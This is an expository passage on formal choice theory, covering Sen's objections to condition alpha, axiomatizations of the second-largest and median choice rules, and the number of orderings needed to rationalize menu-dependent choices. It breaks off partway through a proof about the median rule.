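# Formal models of menu-dependent choice: the second-largest rule, the median rule and multiple rationales

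## Condition alpha and Sen's examples against it

Choice theory, a field shared by economics and philosophy, studies how a person's choices on different occasions fit together. Economists usually explain those choices by assuming that the person ranks all the options she might face and always chooses the highest-ranked one available. Anyone who chooses this way satisfies certain consistency conditions, which economists came to treat both as testable predictions and as part of choosing rationally. In 1993 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that a sensible person can violate even the weakest of these conditions. The formal work that followed deals with menu-dependent choice, in which how two options compare depends on what else is available.

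In the simplest case, a guest who does not want to look greedy is offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, and takes the medium one. If offered only the small and the medium slice, she would have taken the small one. The example goes back to Sen. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) describe his guest as someone at a college tea party who consistently picks the second-largest slice.

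Some definitions make it possible to say exactly what is odd about her. A menu is the set of options available on one occasion of choice. A choice function c picks one option, c(A), from every non-empty menu A. Write s, m and l for the three slices. The guest's choice function is then:

- c({s, m, l}) = m
- c({m, l}) = m
- c({s, l}) = s
- c({s, m}) = s

If the plate has only one slice, she takes it. A linear ordering is a ranking that is complete and has no ties, so one of any two options is above the other, and transitive, so if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z.

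Condition alpha says that if a person chooses an option from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols, if c(A) belongs to B and B is a subset of A, then c(B) = c(A). Someone who picks the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange should still pick it when the orange is gone. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, calls alpha the weakest of the classical conditions on choice functions and, at first sight, a fairly irresistible one. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) lists several names for it: contraction consistency, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the Chernoff axiom (from a 1954 paper) and property α, Sen's own label from 1971. The guest violates alpha because she takes m from all three slices but switches to s when l is removed, even though m is still there.

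Condition gamma requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen from their union. This condition is called Expansion in work on shortlists. The guest also violates gamma, since she chooses s from {s, m} and from {s, l} but m from {s, m, l}.

Anyone who picks a single option from each menu and breaks gamma, as she does, also breaks alpha. Suppose she takes x from A and from B, but y from their union. Then y is in A or B, say A, and alpha requires her to take y from A, but she took x. Someone can, however, break alpha and still satisfy gamma. Suppose she chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, and chooses y from all three. She breaks alpha because she chooses x over y once z is removed. She satisfies gamma because any option she picks from two menus she also picks from their union.

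### Alpha and a single ordering

Alpha matters because of a theorem that Kalai and colleagues take as their starting point. A choice function defined on all non-empty menus of a finite set satisfies alpha exactly when a single linear ordering explains it, meaning that c(A) is the top-ranked member of A for every menu A.

One direction holds because if c(A) ranks above everything else in A, it also ranks above everything else in any subset of A that contains it, so it is chosen from that subset too.

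For the other direction, suppose that alpha holds, and construct the ordering from the choices. Let X be the set of all n options. The choice from X, x₁ = c(X), ranks first. The choice from the options that remain without x₁ is x₂, which ranks second. Removing x₂ as well and continuing in the same way gives every option a place. This construction uses only n menus, so it remains to show that the ranking gives the right choice from all the others. Take any menu A and let xₖ be its highest-ranked member. A contains none of the options ranked above xₖ, so it lies inside the menu {xₖ, …, xₙ}. By construction, the person chose xₖ from that menu. Since xₖ is also in A, alpha gives c(A) = xₖ.

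Ten options form 1,023 non-empty menus, and under alpha ten choices determine all the rest. The same procedure gives a ranking for the cake-taker. She takes m from the full plate, so m ranks first, and she takes s from {s, l}, so s ranks second and l last. This ranking (medium, small, large) matches her choices from six of the seven menus but fails on {s, m}, where it predicts the medium slice and she takes the small one. The ranking does not reflect anything she cares about, and the number of wrong predictions grows as slices are added. In Baccelli's example, the slices increase in size, and the guest takes the first from a plate of two, the second once a larger third slice is added, and the third once a still larger fourth is added. Each of these changes in choice violates alpha.

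The theorem needs choices from all menus. Dean's lecture slides, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, give the standard example of what can go wrong without them. Suppose an observer sees only that a person chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. These choices satisfy alpha, because none of the three menus contains another, but no ordering fits them. Her choices violate alpha only once she also chooses from all three options, because whichever one she picks, she has already rejected it in one of the pairs.

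If a person may regard several options as equally choosable, the choice from A becomes a set C(A), and alpha requires that any member of C(A) still available in a smaller menu belong to the choice set there. Alpha then no longer guarantees an ordering, even one with ties. For example, someone might accept either x or y from {x, y} but only x from {x, y, z}, and choose either of them over z in a pair. Her choices satisfy alpha, but no single ranking fits them, because x and y would have to be tied in the first menu and unequal in the second. Dean proves that alpha does guarantee an ordering with ties when combined with a condition called beta, which requires that if x and y are both choosable from a menu, and one of them is choosable from a larger menu, the other is too.

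### What Sen argued

Sen objected to one way of interpreting results like this theorem. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to build a theory of consumer behaviour free of any trace of the concept of utility, and in 1949 Ian Little hoped to explain behaviour by reference to behaviour alone. If conditions such as alpha are all there is to rational choice, an observer can check a person's rationality from a table of her choices without asking what she wanted. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls this idea of consistency "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something external to the choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

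Sen makes his case with two choices, set out in Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008): a person chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This violates alpha. But the two choices conflict only on some view of what the person is trying to achieve, and for certain aims they are compatible, because choices do not contradict each other in the way that a sentence and its denial do.

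Baccelli separates the negative claim that no formal consistency condition binds a rational person without exception from the positive claim that such a condition binds only under assumptions about what the person prefers. The positive claim could be true even if the negative one is false, because there may always be a description of a person's options under which alpha holds, once an observer knows enough about her aims. Sen's examples have to support both claims, but they support one better than the other.

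### Norms of conduct

A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She can take it (y) or take nothing (x), and out of good manners she takes nothing. If the basket had also held a second apple (z), she would have taken y. Her behaviour is not confused, because the second apple makes it polite to take the first. In a similar example, a person choosing a slice of cake has manners that forbid taking the largest one, and which slice is largest depends on what else is on the plate.

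Bossert and Suzumura model this idea by representing a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it. The chosen option must be permitted and at least as good as every other permitted option. For the cake-taker, the list pairs every plate of two or more slices with its largest slice. This list and the ordering "larger is better" together imply all her choices, including the switch from m to s.

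The device is perhaps too flexible. Bossert and Suzumura allow a norm to come from anywhere, as long as it leaves at least one option open on each menu. An observer could therefore "explain" any choice function, however erratic, by a norm that forbids everything except what the person chose. Sen's positive claim applies here too, because the observer needs some independent reason to believe in the norm, such as knowledge of table manners, to rule out such explanations.

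Another reply is to redescribe the options. If the slices are described by their rank on the plate ("largest", "second-largest" and so on), the guest always picks the second-largest and satisfies alpha. Baccelli thinks this fairly describes how she sees the cake, and so doubts Sen's negative claim. But he grants that nobody could settle on this description without already knowing that she cares about rank. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, reach much the same view in a different way. They rebuild the standard model so that the examples no longer violate its conditions, but hold that Sen's basic point still holds. Redescription also loses information, because {s, m} and {m, l} become the same menu when described by rank, and we can no longer say that the guest takes a different slice from each.

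### Menus that carry information

Sen's other kind of case has a forerunner in a 1957 story by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' retelling, a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant learns that the day's dishes are steak and fish, and orders fish. The waiter then tells him that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. The customer wants neither, but he changes his order to steak. He prefers steak to fish only where the kitchen can cook it well, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

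In Sen's version a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. Sen speaks of the "epistemic value" of the menu, because she learns something about her host from the longer one. Bossert and Suzumura show that her tastes need not change. Suppose she ranks tea in a cocaine-free house above staying at home, and staying at home above tea in a house where people take cocaine. When she is offered only tea, she doesn't know which kind of house it is, and she takes the chance. The offer of cocaine rules out the cocaine-free house, so she stays at home.

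Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of case by whether the chooser's criterion depends on the menu. The diner wants a well-cooked steak, a goal he can state without mentioning the other dishes, and he uses the menu only as evidence of how well the steak will be cooked. The cake-taker wants to avoid the largest slice, and which slice that is depends on what else is on the plate. Luce and Raiffa also gave an example of this second kind, in which an arbitrator considers how far each party falls short of the most she could have had. If the outcomes that were best for one party are removed, the old settlement may leave her with no shortfall and the other party with a large one, so the arbitrator chooses a new settlement.

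Baccelli's objection applies only to the cases in which the menu conveys information. A choice function assigns a choice to each menu, and the order in which the menus appear should not matter. Once someone has heard a host offer cocaine, she will not go to tea with him even if he withdraws the offer, because she now knows what sort of host he is. If she learns everything she can from the menus before choosing from any of them, the violation of alpha disappears. One possible reply is that the function records what she would choose on first seeing each menu, with a new host every time, in which case alpha still fails. But then "tea" refers to different prospects on different menus, and it is doubtful that she ever rejected the same thing she had chosen.

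Some defenders of alpha go further and hold that it was meant only for changes of menu from which the chooser learns nothing new about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* doubts that anyone can identify those changes without relying on criteria of the same type as alpha. Even if someone could, the restriction would not exclude the cake example, because the guest can see every slice and learns nothing about the taste or size of the others when a larger one is added. Cases based on norms are therefore harder to reconcile with alpha than cases where the chooser learns something from the menu.

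The guest's choices are also more orderly than choices made on a whim, which would break alpha too but without a consistent pattern. If a plate holds three or more slices, removing one smaller than her choice doesn't change what she takes, and removing the largest moves her down exactly one place. Sen's argument establishes that a table of choices cannot by itself show whether a violation of alpha is reasonable. It leaves open whether choices that break alpha for a reason satisfy other conditions strict enough to replace it. These might be axioms that single out the second-largest rule, or a requirement that a short list of orderings together account for the choices in place of a single ordering.

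## Axioms for choosing the second largest and the median

If a norm may forbid anything, every set of choices is consistent with some norm, so the first formal work after Sen dealt with particular norms. Baigent later gave a reason for this approach in *Choice, norms and revealed preference* (2007). Baigent found that when a person chooses in stages and applies a norm in at least one of them, the final choices may or may not look like the pursuit of a single preference, so an observer who wants to say more has to ask which norm the person applied.

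Most of the work concerns two norms, one against taking the largest option and one in favour of taking the middle one. In *Rationality and External Reference*, Gaertner and Xu (1996) call such norms external references and argue that analysing a person's rationality sensibly requires specifying the references she appeals to. For each norm they look for a characterization, which is a list of axioms that mention only the person's choices and hold exactly when those choices follow the rule under some ordering of the options. An observer could use such a list to recognise the cake-taker's rule from a table of her choices, without knowing the size of any slice.

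### The second-largest rule with ties

Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, characterize a person who takes the second-largest option if one option is larger than all the others, and otherwise takes the largest ones. Let R be the relation "at least as large as", which allows ties. For a menu S, G(S, R) is the set of greatest options, those at least as large as everything else in S. G*(S, R) is the same set if it has exactly one member, and is empty otherwise. The rule, as Bossert and Suzumura restate it, is

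C(S) = G(S \ G*(S, R), R),

where the backslash means "without". The guest sets aside the largest slice if it has no equal, and then chooses the largest of what remains. Applied to plates with slices of various sizes, the formula gives these results:

| Plate | Greatest, G | Set aside, G* | What remains | Choice, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 6, 3 | 8 | 8 | 6, 6, 3 | both 6s |
| 8, 8, 5 | both 8s | nothing | 8, 8, 5 | both 8s |
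| 8, 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | nothing | nothing |

If someone else takes one of the 8s from the plate of 8, 8 and 5, the guest violates alpha by switching to the 5 even though the other 8 is still there.

If the plate holds only one slice, the formula leaves the guest with nothing. Bossert and Suzumura conclude that Baigent and Gaertner implicitly excluded one-option menus, because Baigent and Gaertner assume that the guest always chooses something. Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, instead reads the 1996 rule as a norm that forbids nothing when there is only one option.

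Bossert and Suzumura also object that the formula does not match the maxim behind it. In words, Baigent and Gaertner let the guest take either of two equally large slices, but the formula selects both. The two agree if C(S) lists the slices she would be willing to take, and she then takes one of them. But a guest who always takes the left-hand one of two equal slices obeys the maxim, and her choice set has one member where the formula gives two. Bossert and Suzumura noted in 2008 that nobody had yet axiomatized the maxim itself.

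They have a more serious objection to the kind of case the rule covers. Suppose a guest who prefers apples finds one apple and one orange in the basket. If R is her own preference, the rule has her take the orange. But she can't infer from her own preference what the others at the table want, and if they all prefer oranges, she has taken the fruit they wanted. The problem doesn't arise with cake, because a guest can assume that everyone would like the larger slice. The rule therefore makes sense as good manners only where R is a ranking that the people at the table share.

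### Xu's axioms without ties

Xu excludes ties and, like Bossert and Suzumura, has a person take the best of the options that a norm permits. If N(A) is the set of options that the norm rules out on menu A, and R is a linear ordering, then C(A) = G(A \ N(A), R). Xu's "modesty-based" norm rules out only the largest option, so the person takes the second largest. If a plate holds only one slice, the norm rules it out and the person takes nothing, which Xu makes an axiom. This axiom suits Sen's guest who leaves the last apple in the basket better than the guest at the tea party, who takes a slice that is on its own.

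Xu proves that a person follows this rule, for some linear ordering, exactly when her choices satisfy five axioms:

- Emptiness of Singleton Choice Situations: she takes nothing from a menu with one option.
- Non-Emptiness of Non-singleton Choice Situations: she takes something from every larger menu.
- Constrained Contraction Consistency: every menu of three or more options contains a reference option, which she does not choose from it, such that alpha holds within that menu for as long as the reference option stays available.
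- Anti-Unanimity: if she takes x from {x, y} and from {x, z}, she does not take x from {x, y, z}.
- Consistency of a Revealed Norm: if she passes over x on some menu, and passes over x again when the only alternative is the option she chose from that menu, then she does not take x from any pair of options on that menu.

A plate with slices of size 3, 5, 6 and 8 illustrates Constrained Contraction Consistency. The guest judges the other slices against the 8, which is the reference option, and takes the 6. If someone removes the 3, the 5 or both, she still takes the 6, as alpha requires. If someone removes the 8, she takes the 5 instead. This violates alpha, which the axiom permits only when the reference option is removed.

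Anti-Unanimity forbids the choice that condition gamma requires. It fits the guest, who takes the small slice from either pair but not from all three. Xu explains that what counts as modest depends on the context. With two slices, the guest must take the smaller one to be modest, but with three she can be modest without taking the smallest.

An observer can recover the ordering from what the guest chooses from each pair. She leaves the larger of two slices, so x ranks above y if she takes y from {x, y}. She always takes one of the two, so this ranks every pair of options. But the pairs alone do not show that she is following the rule, because someone who prefers smaller slices would make the same choice from every pair. Their choices differ only when there are three or more slices.

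It remains to show that the comparisons are transitive. Suppose they are not. Then three options form a cycle, in which she takes y from {x, y}, z from {y, z} and x from {x, z}. Suppose she takes y from {x, y, z}. She then passes over x both on this menu and in {x, y}, so by Consistency of a Revealed Norm she cannot take x from {x, z}, but she does. The same argument applies to y if she takes z from the three, and to z if she takes x. No cycle is possible, so the comparisons form a linear ordering. Xu's own proof works through the cases separately and also uses Constrained Contraction Consistency.

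Now take any menu A of three or more options, and write a₁ for its largest option, a₂ for the next and so on. Two steps show that she chooses a₂:

- She does not take a₁. If she did, Constrained Contraction Consistency would supply a reference option r, and she would have to take a₁ from {r, a₁} as well. But she leaves the larger option in every pair.
- She does not take any option b below a₂. If she did, she would have passed over a₂ on A, and she also passes over it in {a₂, b}. Consistency of a Revealed Norm would then stop her from taking a₂ from {a₁, a₂}, which she does.

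Xu uses Anti-Unanimity to exclude the options below a₂. Consistency of a Revealed Norm already excludes them, so Anti-Unanimity follows from the other axioms and can be dropped from the theorem. The proof also does not use one-option menus, so if the first axiom is replaced by its opposite, that she takes any option offered alone, the axioms characterize the guest at the tea party.

For a person who takes exactly one option from each menu, *Good Enough* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2018) reduces Baigent and Gaertner's axioms to two conditions. First, if she takes x from {x, y} and from {x, z}, she does not take x from any menu containing all three. Second, every menu contains an option, other than her choice, that she rejects in every pair with another member of the menu. The second condition rules out cycles in her choices from pairs, and the option that loses all its pairs must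 be the largest. Any option in third place or lower wins its pairs against the two largest, so she cannot take it under the first condition, and only the second largest is left. The first condition extends Anti-Unanimity to larger menus, which fits Xu's remark that Baigent and Gaertner used a slightly stronger axiom of the same kind.

These characterizations assume that an observer knows the choice from every menu. Barberà and colleagues prove that when some choices are missing, deciding whether any ordering fits the rest under the second-largest rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Quick tests do exist for whether a person always takes her best option, or always takes one of her best two.

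The difficulty arises even with small menus. If she takes a from {a, y, z}, the rule implies that a lies between y and z in size, but not whether y or z is larger. If she also takes a from {a, x}, then x is larger than a, so x is larger than at least one of y and z. A record may contain many such either-or conditions, and an observer may have to try very many combinations to find an ordering that satisfies them all.

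Lahiri (2000), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Choosing The Second Best*, gave two characterizations of the rule without ties and asked whether anything besides politeness or altruism might lead someone to avoid the best option. Lahiri (2002), under the same title, added three more. The later paper also shows that choices that appear suboptimal can always be rationalized by placing the options in a larger space, which is formally similar to the reply that redescribes slices by their rank.

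Banerjee's *Characterization of a second-best rationalizable choice function with full domain* (2022) covers all menus, including those with one option, by letting a person take a best option only when there is no second-best one. If "second-best" means the best of the options below the top, this person takes the 5 from a plate of 8, 8 and 5, whereas Baigent and Gaertner's guest takes an 8. In 2024 Banerjee extended the approach to the k-th best option, for any whole number k. A further characterization, from 2025, covers acyclic relations, which have no cycles of strict preference but need not be transitive.

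### The median rule

A person who takes the middle option does not fit Banerjee's scheme, because the position she chooses depends on the size of the menu. For example, she takes the second of three options but the third of five. Xu connects this norm with Confucius's teaching that a person should strike a balance when choosing. Gaertner and Xu (1999), in *On rationalizability of choice functions*, characterize the rule and observe that it violates most of the standard conditions on how choices change when a menu shrinks or grows.

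A menu with an even number of options has two middle options. Gaertner and Xu's chooser accepts either, while Xu's takes the lower one. Given slices of size 1, 2, 3 and 4, Gaertner and Xu's chooser accepts the slice of size 2 or 3, and Xu's takes the slice of size 2.

This difference affects what an observer can learn about the ordering. Gaertner and Xu's chooser accepts either member of every pair, so choices from pairs reveal nothing about it. Choices from menus of three reveal which option lies between the other two, but not which end is the top, because reversing an ordering doesn't change its middle option. Xu's chooser always takes the smaller of two options, so choices from pairs reveal the whole ordering, as they do for the second-largest rule.

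Xu's median rule and the second-largest rule give the same choices on menus of two or three options, so the guest with three slices could be following either. The two rules differ once there are four slices. If the sizes are 3, 5, 6 and 8, the median rule selects the 5 and the second-largest rule selects the 6.

Xu characterizes the lower-median rule with five axioms. The first three require that the person take an option offered alone, take something from every larger menu, and satisfy Anti-Unanimity. The fourth, Minimal Consistency of Rejection, requires that if she passes over x in {x, y, z} and in {x, y}, she does not take x from {x, z}. This rules out cycles in her choices from pairs. In a cycle over three options, she takes each option from one of its pairs and passes over it in the other, so the two options she passes over when choosing from all three would violate the axiom.

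The fourth axiom also determines her choice from any three options, with a₁ ranked above a₂ and a₂ above a₃. She chooses a₂ from {a₁, a₂} but not from {a₂, a₃}. If she also didn't choose a₂ from the three, the axiom would prevent her from choosing it from {a₁, a₂}, so she must choose a₂ from the three. This argument doesn't need Anti-Unanimity either.

The remaining axiom, Independence of Rejected Alternatives, extends the result to larger menus, but Xu states it too broadly. It requires every menu A of three or more options to contain two options, neither chosen from A, whose deletion leaves the choice from every menu inside A unchanged. The median rule itself violates this requirement. A chooser following the rule takes a₂ from {a₁, a₂, a₃}, so the two deleted options must be a₁ and a₃. She takes a₃ from {a₂, a₃}, but deleting a₁ and a₃ from that menu leaves only a₂, so her choice changes.

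No choice function on three or more options satisfies all five axioms as written. Let x be one of the two deletable options. The chooser takes x from the menu {x}, but deleting x leaves that menu empty, so she takes nothing.

The axiom has to be restricted to menus that contain both of the options that can be deleted and at least one other. The median rule then satisfies it, because removing the largest and smallest options does not change the median.

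Xu's proof needs only this restricted version. Suppose x and y are the two deletable options on a menu of four or more. For any other option b on the menu, she takes b from {x, y, b}, because deleting x and y leaves only b. She takes the middle option from any three, so b lies between x and y. This holds for every b, so x and y are the largest and smallest options on the menu. Removing them does not change her choice, and the same step applies to the menu that remains. From slices of size 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, for example, the step removes the 3 and the 9. She takes the 6 from the remaining three, so she takes it from all five.

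Gaertner and Xu also compared the median rule with the second-largest rule and ordinary maximization, beginning with linear orderings in *Optimization and External Reference* (1997). A second paper from 1999, *On the structure of choice under different external references*, gives all three rules a common axiomatic structure, which shows where they agree and where they differ.

### Refusing to choose

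Some norms lead a person to choose nothing. Gaertner and Xu (2004), in *Procedural choice*, study people who refuse to choose from a menu because they object to how it came about, so the choice set is empty. Their motivating example comes from Sen. A government bans every newspaper except its own, and a reader who might have picked the government's paper from a full newsstand now refuses to buy it in protest at the ban.

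Xu formulates two versions of this norm. Under the stronger one, a person never takes an option that she would refuse if it were offered alone. This is equivalent to excluding the same options from every menu and maximizing over the rest, so she never switches from one option to another in violation of alpha. The newspaper reader does not fit this version, because she would buy the government's paper if other papers were on sale.

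Under the weaker version, a person refuses a whole menu if and only if she would refuse each of its options when offered alone. If at least one option is acceptable alone, she chooses from the menu and may take anything on it. This fits the reader, provided that she would buy at least one of the independent papers if it were the only one left. It does not fit someone who would boycott any newspaper left after the others were banned, because it implies that this person would also boycott the full newsstand.

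## Explaining choices by several orderings

Xu's axioms are useful to an observer who already suspects that a person follows a particular rule. Kalai and colleagues consider an observer who knows only what the person chose from every menu, not what the options are or what she cares about. If no single ordering explains her choices, this observer can try several, each explaining her choices from some of the menus.

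A rationalization by multiple rationales of a choice function c is a list of linear orderings, called rationales, such that for every menu A, at least one of them ranks c(A) highest among the options in A. Two rationales are enough for the guest with three slices. The ordering "medium, large, small" explains her choice of the medium slice from the full plate and from {m, l}, and "small, large, medium" explains her choice of the small slice from {s, m} and from {s, l}.

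Every choice function has such a list, because an observer can give each menu its own ordering with the person's choice at the top. No choices could therefore count against the claim that someone has several rationales. This is why Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, call the model non-testable. They study a stricter model, in which a person accepts an option exactly when at least one of her rationales ranks it first. For example, a mother renting a film for two children accepts either child's favourite. Her choices must satisfy alpha because each child's do, so the stricter model cannot explain the cake-taker. Kalai and colleagues' model can, because it lets the observer ignore an ordering on any menu where its top option is not the one chosen.

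Some list of orderings always rationalizes c, so the measure of interest is r(c), the smallest number of orderings needed. If r(c) = 1, the person's choices satisfy alpha. Kalai and colleagues consider the explanation less meaningful the larger r(c) is. On one interpretation, the person learns something about the options from the menu itself. She sorts the menus into groups, as if each group were a different state of the world, and applies one ordering within each group.

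### Procedures that need few orderings

Explaining the choices of the diner who switches dishes when he hears about the frog's legs takes two orderings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without them.

Two orderings are also enough to explain the choices of someone who acts morally only when morality doesn't demand too much. Suppose she gives as much to charity as she can, unless the largest gift on offer is more than she can bear, in which case she does what suits her best. If she can give nothing or $10, she gives $10. If she can also give $1,000, the largest gift is too much for her and she gives nothing. These choices violate alpha, but they can be explained by one ordering based on generosity and another based on self-interest.

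With a small change to this procedure, one ordering is enough to explain her choices. Suppose she makes the largest gift on the menu if it is generous enough to be worth making, and follows self-interest if no gift is. An observer can rank all the worthwhile gifts first, from most to least generous, and everything else below them by self-interest. This ordering matches her choice from every menu. A person can therefore switch between two motives without violating alpha.

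In Kalai and colleagues' third example, a recruiting officer finds the academic field with the most candidates and hires the best candidate from that field. If there are J fields, each with at least two possible candidates, explaining the officer's choices takes exactly J orderings. J are enough because, for each field, the observer can take the officer's ranking of all the candidates and move the members of that field to the top. Fewer are not enough. For each field, there is a menu containing the best candidate from every field plus a second candidate from the given field. The officer hires the given field's best candidate from this menu, so each of these J menus leads to a different hire, although all J top candidates are on every menu. An ordering that explains one of these choices ranks the person hired above the other top candidates, so it cannot explain any of the other choices.

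### How many orderings a person can need

With N options, N orderings are enough, because the observer can put a different option at the top of each and explain any choice by the ordering with the chosen option at the top. Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 are always enough. Let b be any option that the person does not choose from the full set X. For each other option a, the observer writes an ordering with a first, b second and the rest in any order.

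- If she chooses an option a other than b, the ordering that starts with a explains her choice.
- If she chooses b, the menu is not X, so it lacks some option x. The ordering that starts with x has b in second place, so b is its highest-ranked option on this menu.

With three options, two orderings are always enough. Of the 24 possible choice functions on three slices of cake, six satisfy alpha and the other 18 have r(c) = 2, so the number of orderings needed does not distinguish the polite guest from someone who breaks alpha on a whim.

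*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) analyses an experiment in which members of an online knitting community chose between four knitted dresses. Each participant chose once from each of the eleven menus containing two or more dresses. For 195 of the 277 participants (70.4%), a single ordering explained all of that person's choices. Someone choosing at random would make choices that fit a single ordering about once in 864 attempts. With four options, Kalai and colleagues' bound is three orderings, so each of the other 82 participants needs two or three.

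On large sets the number of orderings needed can vary much more, but almost all choice functions need N − 1. The proof begins by showing that the orderings on a shortest list can all have different options at the top. If a is at the top of two orderings, the observer can move it to the bottom of one of them. The other ordering still explains every choice of a. The altered ordering still explains the other choices it explained before, because those came from menus without a. If its new top option is also at the top of another ordering, the observer repeats the step.

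Now suppose that N − 2 or fewer orderings are enough to explain some choice function. Then at least two options, a and b, are not at the top of any of these orderings. Let T be the set of top options from the orderings that rank a above b. We can assume that T has at most (N − 2)/2 members, swapping the names of a and b if necessary. The person cannot choose a from a menu that contains a, b and all of T, because every ordering that ranks a above b also ranks a member of T above a, and every other ordering ranks b above a.

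At least 2^((N−2)/2) menus contain a, b and all of T, and she must avoid a on every one of them. A randomly selected choice function avoids a on any one menu with a probability of at most 1 − 1/N. There are fewer than N² · 2^N ways to pick a, b and T. The share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 orderings is therefore at most

(1 − 1/N)^(2^((N−2)/2)) · N² · 2^N.

For N = 20, the first factor is 0.95 to the power of 512, or about 3.9 × 10⁻¹², and the other two multiply to about 4.2 × 10⁸. So at most about 0.16% of choice functions on 20 options need fewer than 19 orderings. For 18 options the formula's value exceeds 1 and so sets no limit, but for 22 options the upper bound is about four in a trillion.

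This argument proves that choice functions with r(c) = N − 1 exist without producing one. Kalai and colleagues found it hard to construct an example for an arbitrary N. In an earlier version of their paper, they used projective geometry to construct examples when N = p² + p + 1 for a prime number p, such as 7, 13 or 31 options.

A low r(c) on a large set is thus very unlikely to arise by chance, but it is weaker evidence that the person uses the orderings on the list, because many other models also fit few choice functions. Petralia (2022) reports in *Essays on Bounded Rationality* that the share of choice functions explained by any of the known testable models goes to zero as the number of options grows. Her choices may therefore follow a pattern that has nothing to do with switching between orderings.

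### The second-largest rule

Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining the cake-taker's rule, which is not itself stated in terms of several orderings, requires log₂ N orderings, rounded up to a whole number, where N is the number of options. The number required therefore grows slowly as N increases.

With four slices, where 1 is the largest and 4 the smallest, two orderings are enough. P ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3 and Q ranks them 3, 4, 1, 2.

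| Menu | Second largest | Top in P | Top in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| {1, 4} | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| {2, 4} | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| {3, 4} | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 4} | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Exactly one of the two orderings matches the guest's choice on each menu. Q matches it when the plate holds just one of the two large slices, because the guest then takes the larger of the small ones. P matches it on all other menus.

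The same idea extends the list whenever the number of slices doubles. With eight slices, the observer splits them into the four largest and the four smallest. If the plate holds two or more of the four largest, the second-largest slice is one of those, and the smaller slices make no difference. If it holds none of them, the choice is among the four smallest. Two orderings cover both cases:

- 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7
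- 3, 4, 1, 2, 7, 8, 5, 6

Suppose there are eight slices, numbered from largest to smallest. The first two orderings each start with one of the four-slice orderings and repeat its pattern for the four smaller slices. They explain the guest's choice from every menu except those with exactly one of the four largest slices. From those menus, the guest takes the largest of the other slices. A third ordering, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4, explains these choices. Each further doubling of the number of slices adds one ordering. When N is not a power of two, the observer can use the list for the next power of two and ignore the slices that don't exist.

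To show that no shorter list works, Kalai and colleagues look at which orderings rank each slice above the smallest one, z. No other slice x can rank above z in every ordering on the list, because the guest takes z from {x, z} and some ordering has to explain that choice.

No two slices can be above z in exactly the same orderings, either. Suppose x and y are, with x larger than y. The guest takes y from {x, y, z}, so some ordering ranks y above both x and z. By assumption, that ordering also ranks x above z, so it runs y, x, z. But the observer can rule out such orderings in advance by moving x below z. If such an ordering explained a choice of x from some menu, y was not on that menu. Since y is smaller than x, the guest would still take x if someone added y. Some other ordering explains that choice, and it also explains the choice of x without y. So the altered ordering was not needed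 to explain any choice of x, and after x is moved down it still explains every other choice it explained before.

Each of the N − 1 slices other than z therefore ranks above z in a different set of orderings. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, excluding the set of all orderings, so N is at most 2ⁿ.

In the four-slice example, P ranks slice 1 below 2 and above 4, but the observer can move slice 1 to the bottom. Slice 2 is then above 4 only in P, slice 3 only in Q, and slice 1 in neither. These slices use all three possible sets of orderings, so a fifth slice would require a third ordering.

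For ten slices, four orderings account for the choices from all 1,023 menus, where an arbitrary choice function could need up to nine.

### The median rule

Kalai and colleagues' median chooser is a voter who places all the candidates on a left–right scale and picks the one in the middle. They define the rule only for menus with an odd number of options, so that the middle is unique. They do not find r exactly, but prove that

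N − 6√N < r ≤ N − √N + 1.

With 10,000 options, explaining the second-largest rule takes 14 orderings, and explaining the median rule takes between 9,401 and 9,901. No choice function on that many options needs more than 9,999, so the median rule is close to the worst case. Xu characterizes each rule with five axioms, so the gap does not come from one rule being harder to state.

The upper limit comes from a list of 9,901 orderings, slightly fewer than the 10,000 candidates. The observer numbers the candidates from left to right and writes one ordering for each candidate from 100 to 10,000, with that candidate first. Each of the 99 leftmost candidates takes second place in 100 of these orderings. If the median of a menu is one of these 99, at most 98 candidates on the menu are to its left, so at most 98 are to its right. At least two of the 100 orderings with the median in second place must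 then start with a candidate who is not on the menu, and any such ordering explains the choice.

For the lower limit, suppose that 9,400 orderings were enough. Kalai and colleagues show that the observer can arrange for the orderings to have different top candidates that form an unbroken stretch of the scale. No ordering has any of the other 600 candidates at the top, and at least 300 of these are on the same side of the stretch. Among the 100 of those nearest to the stretch, one, say z, ranks above the other 99 in at most 100 orderings, because there are fewer than 10,000 orderings.

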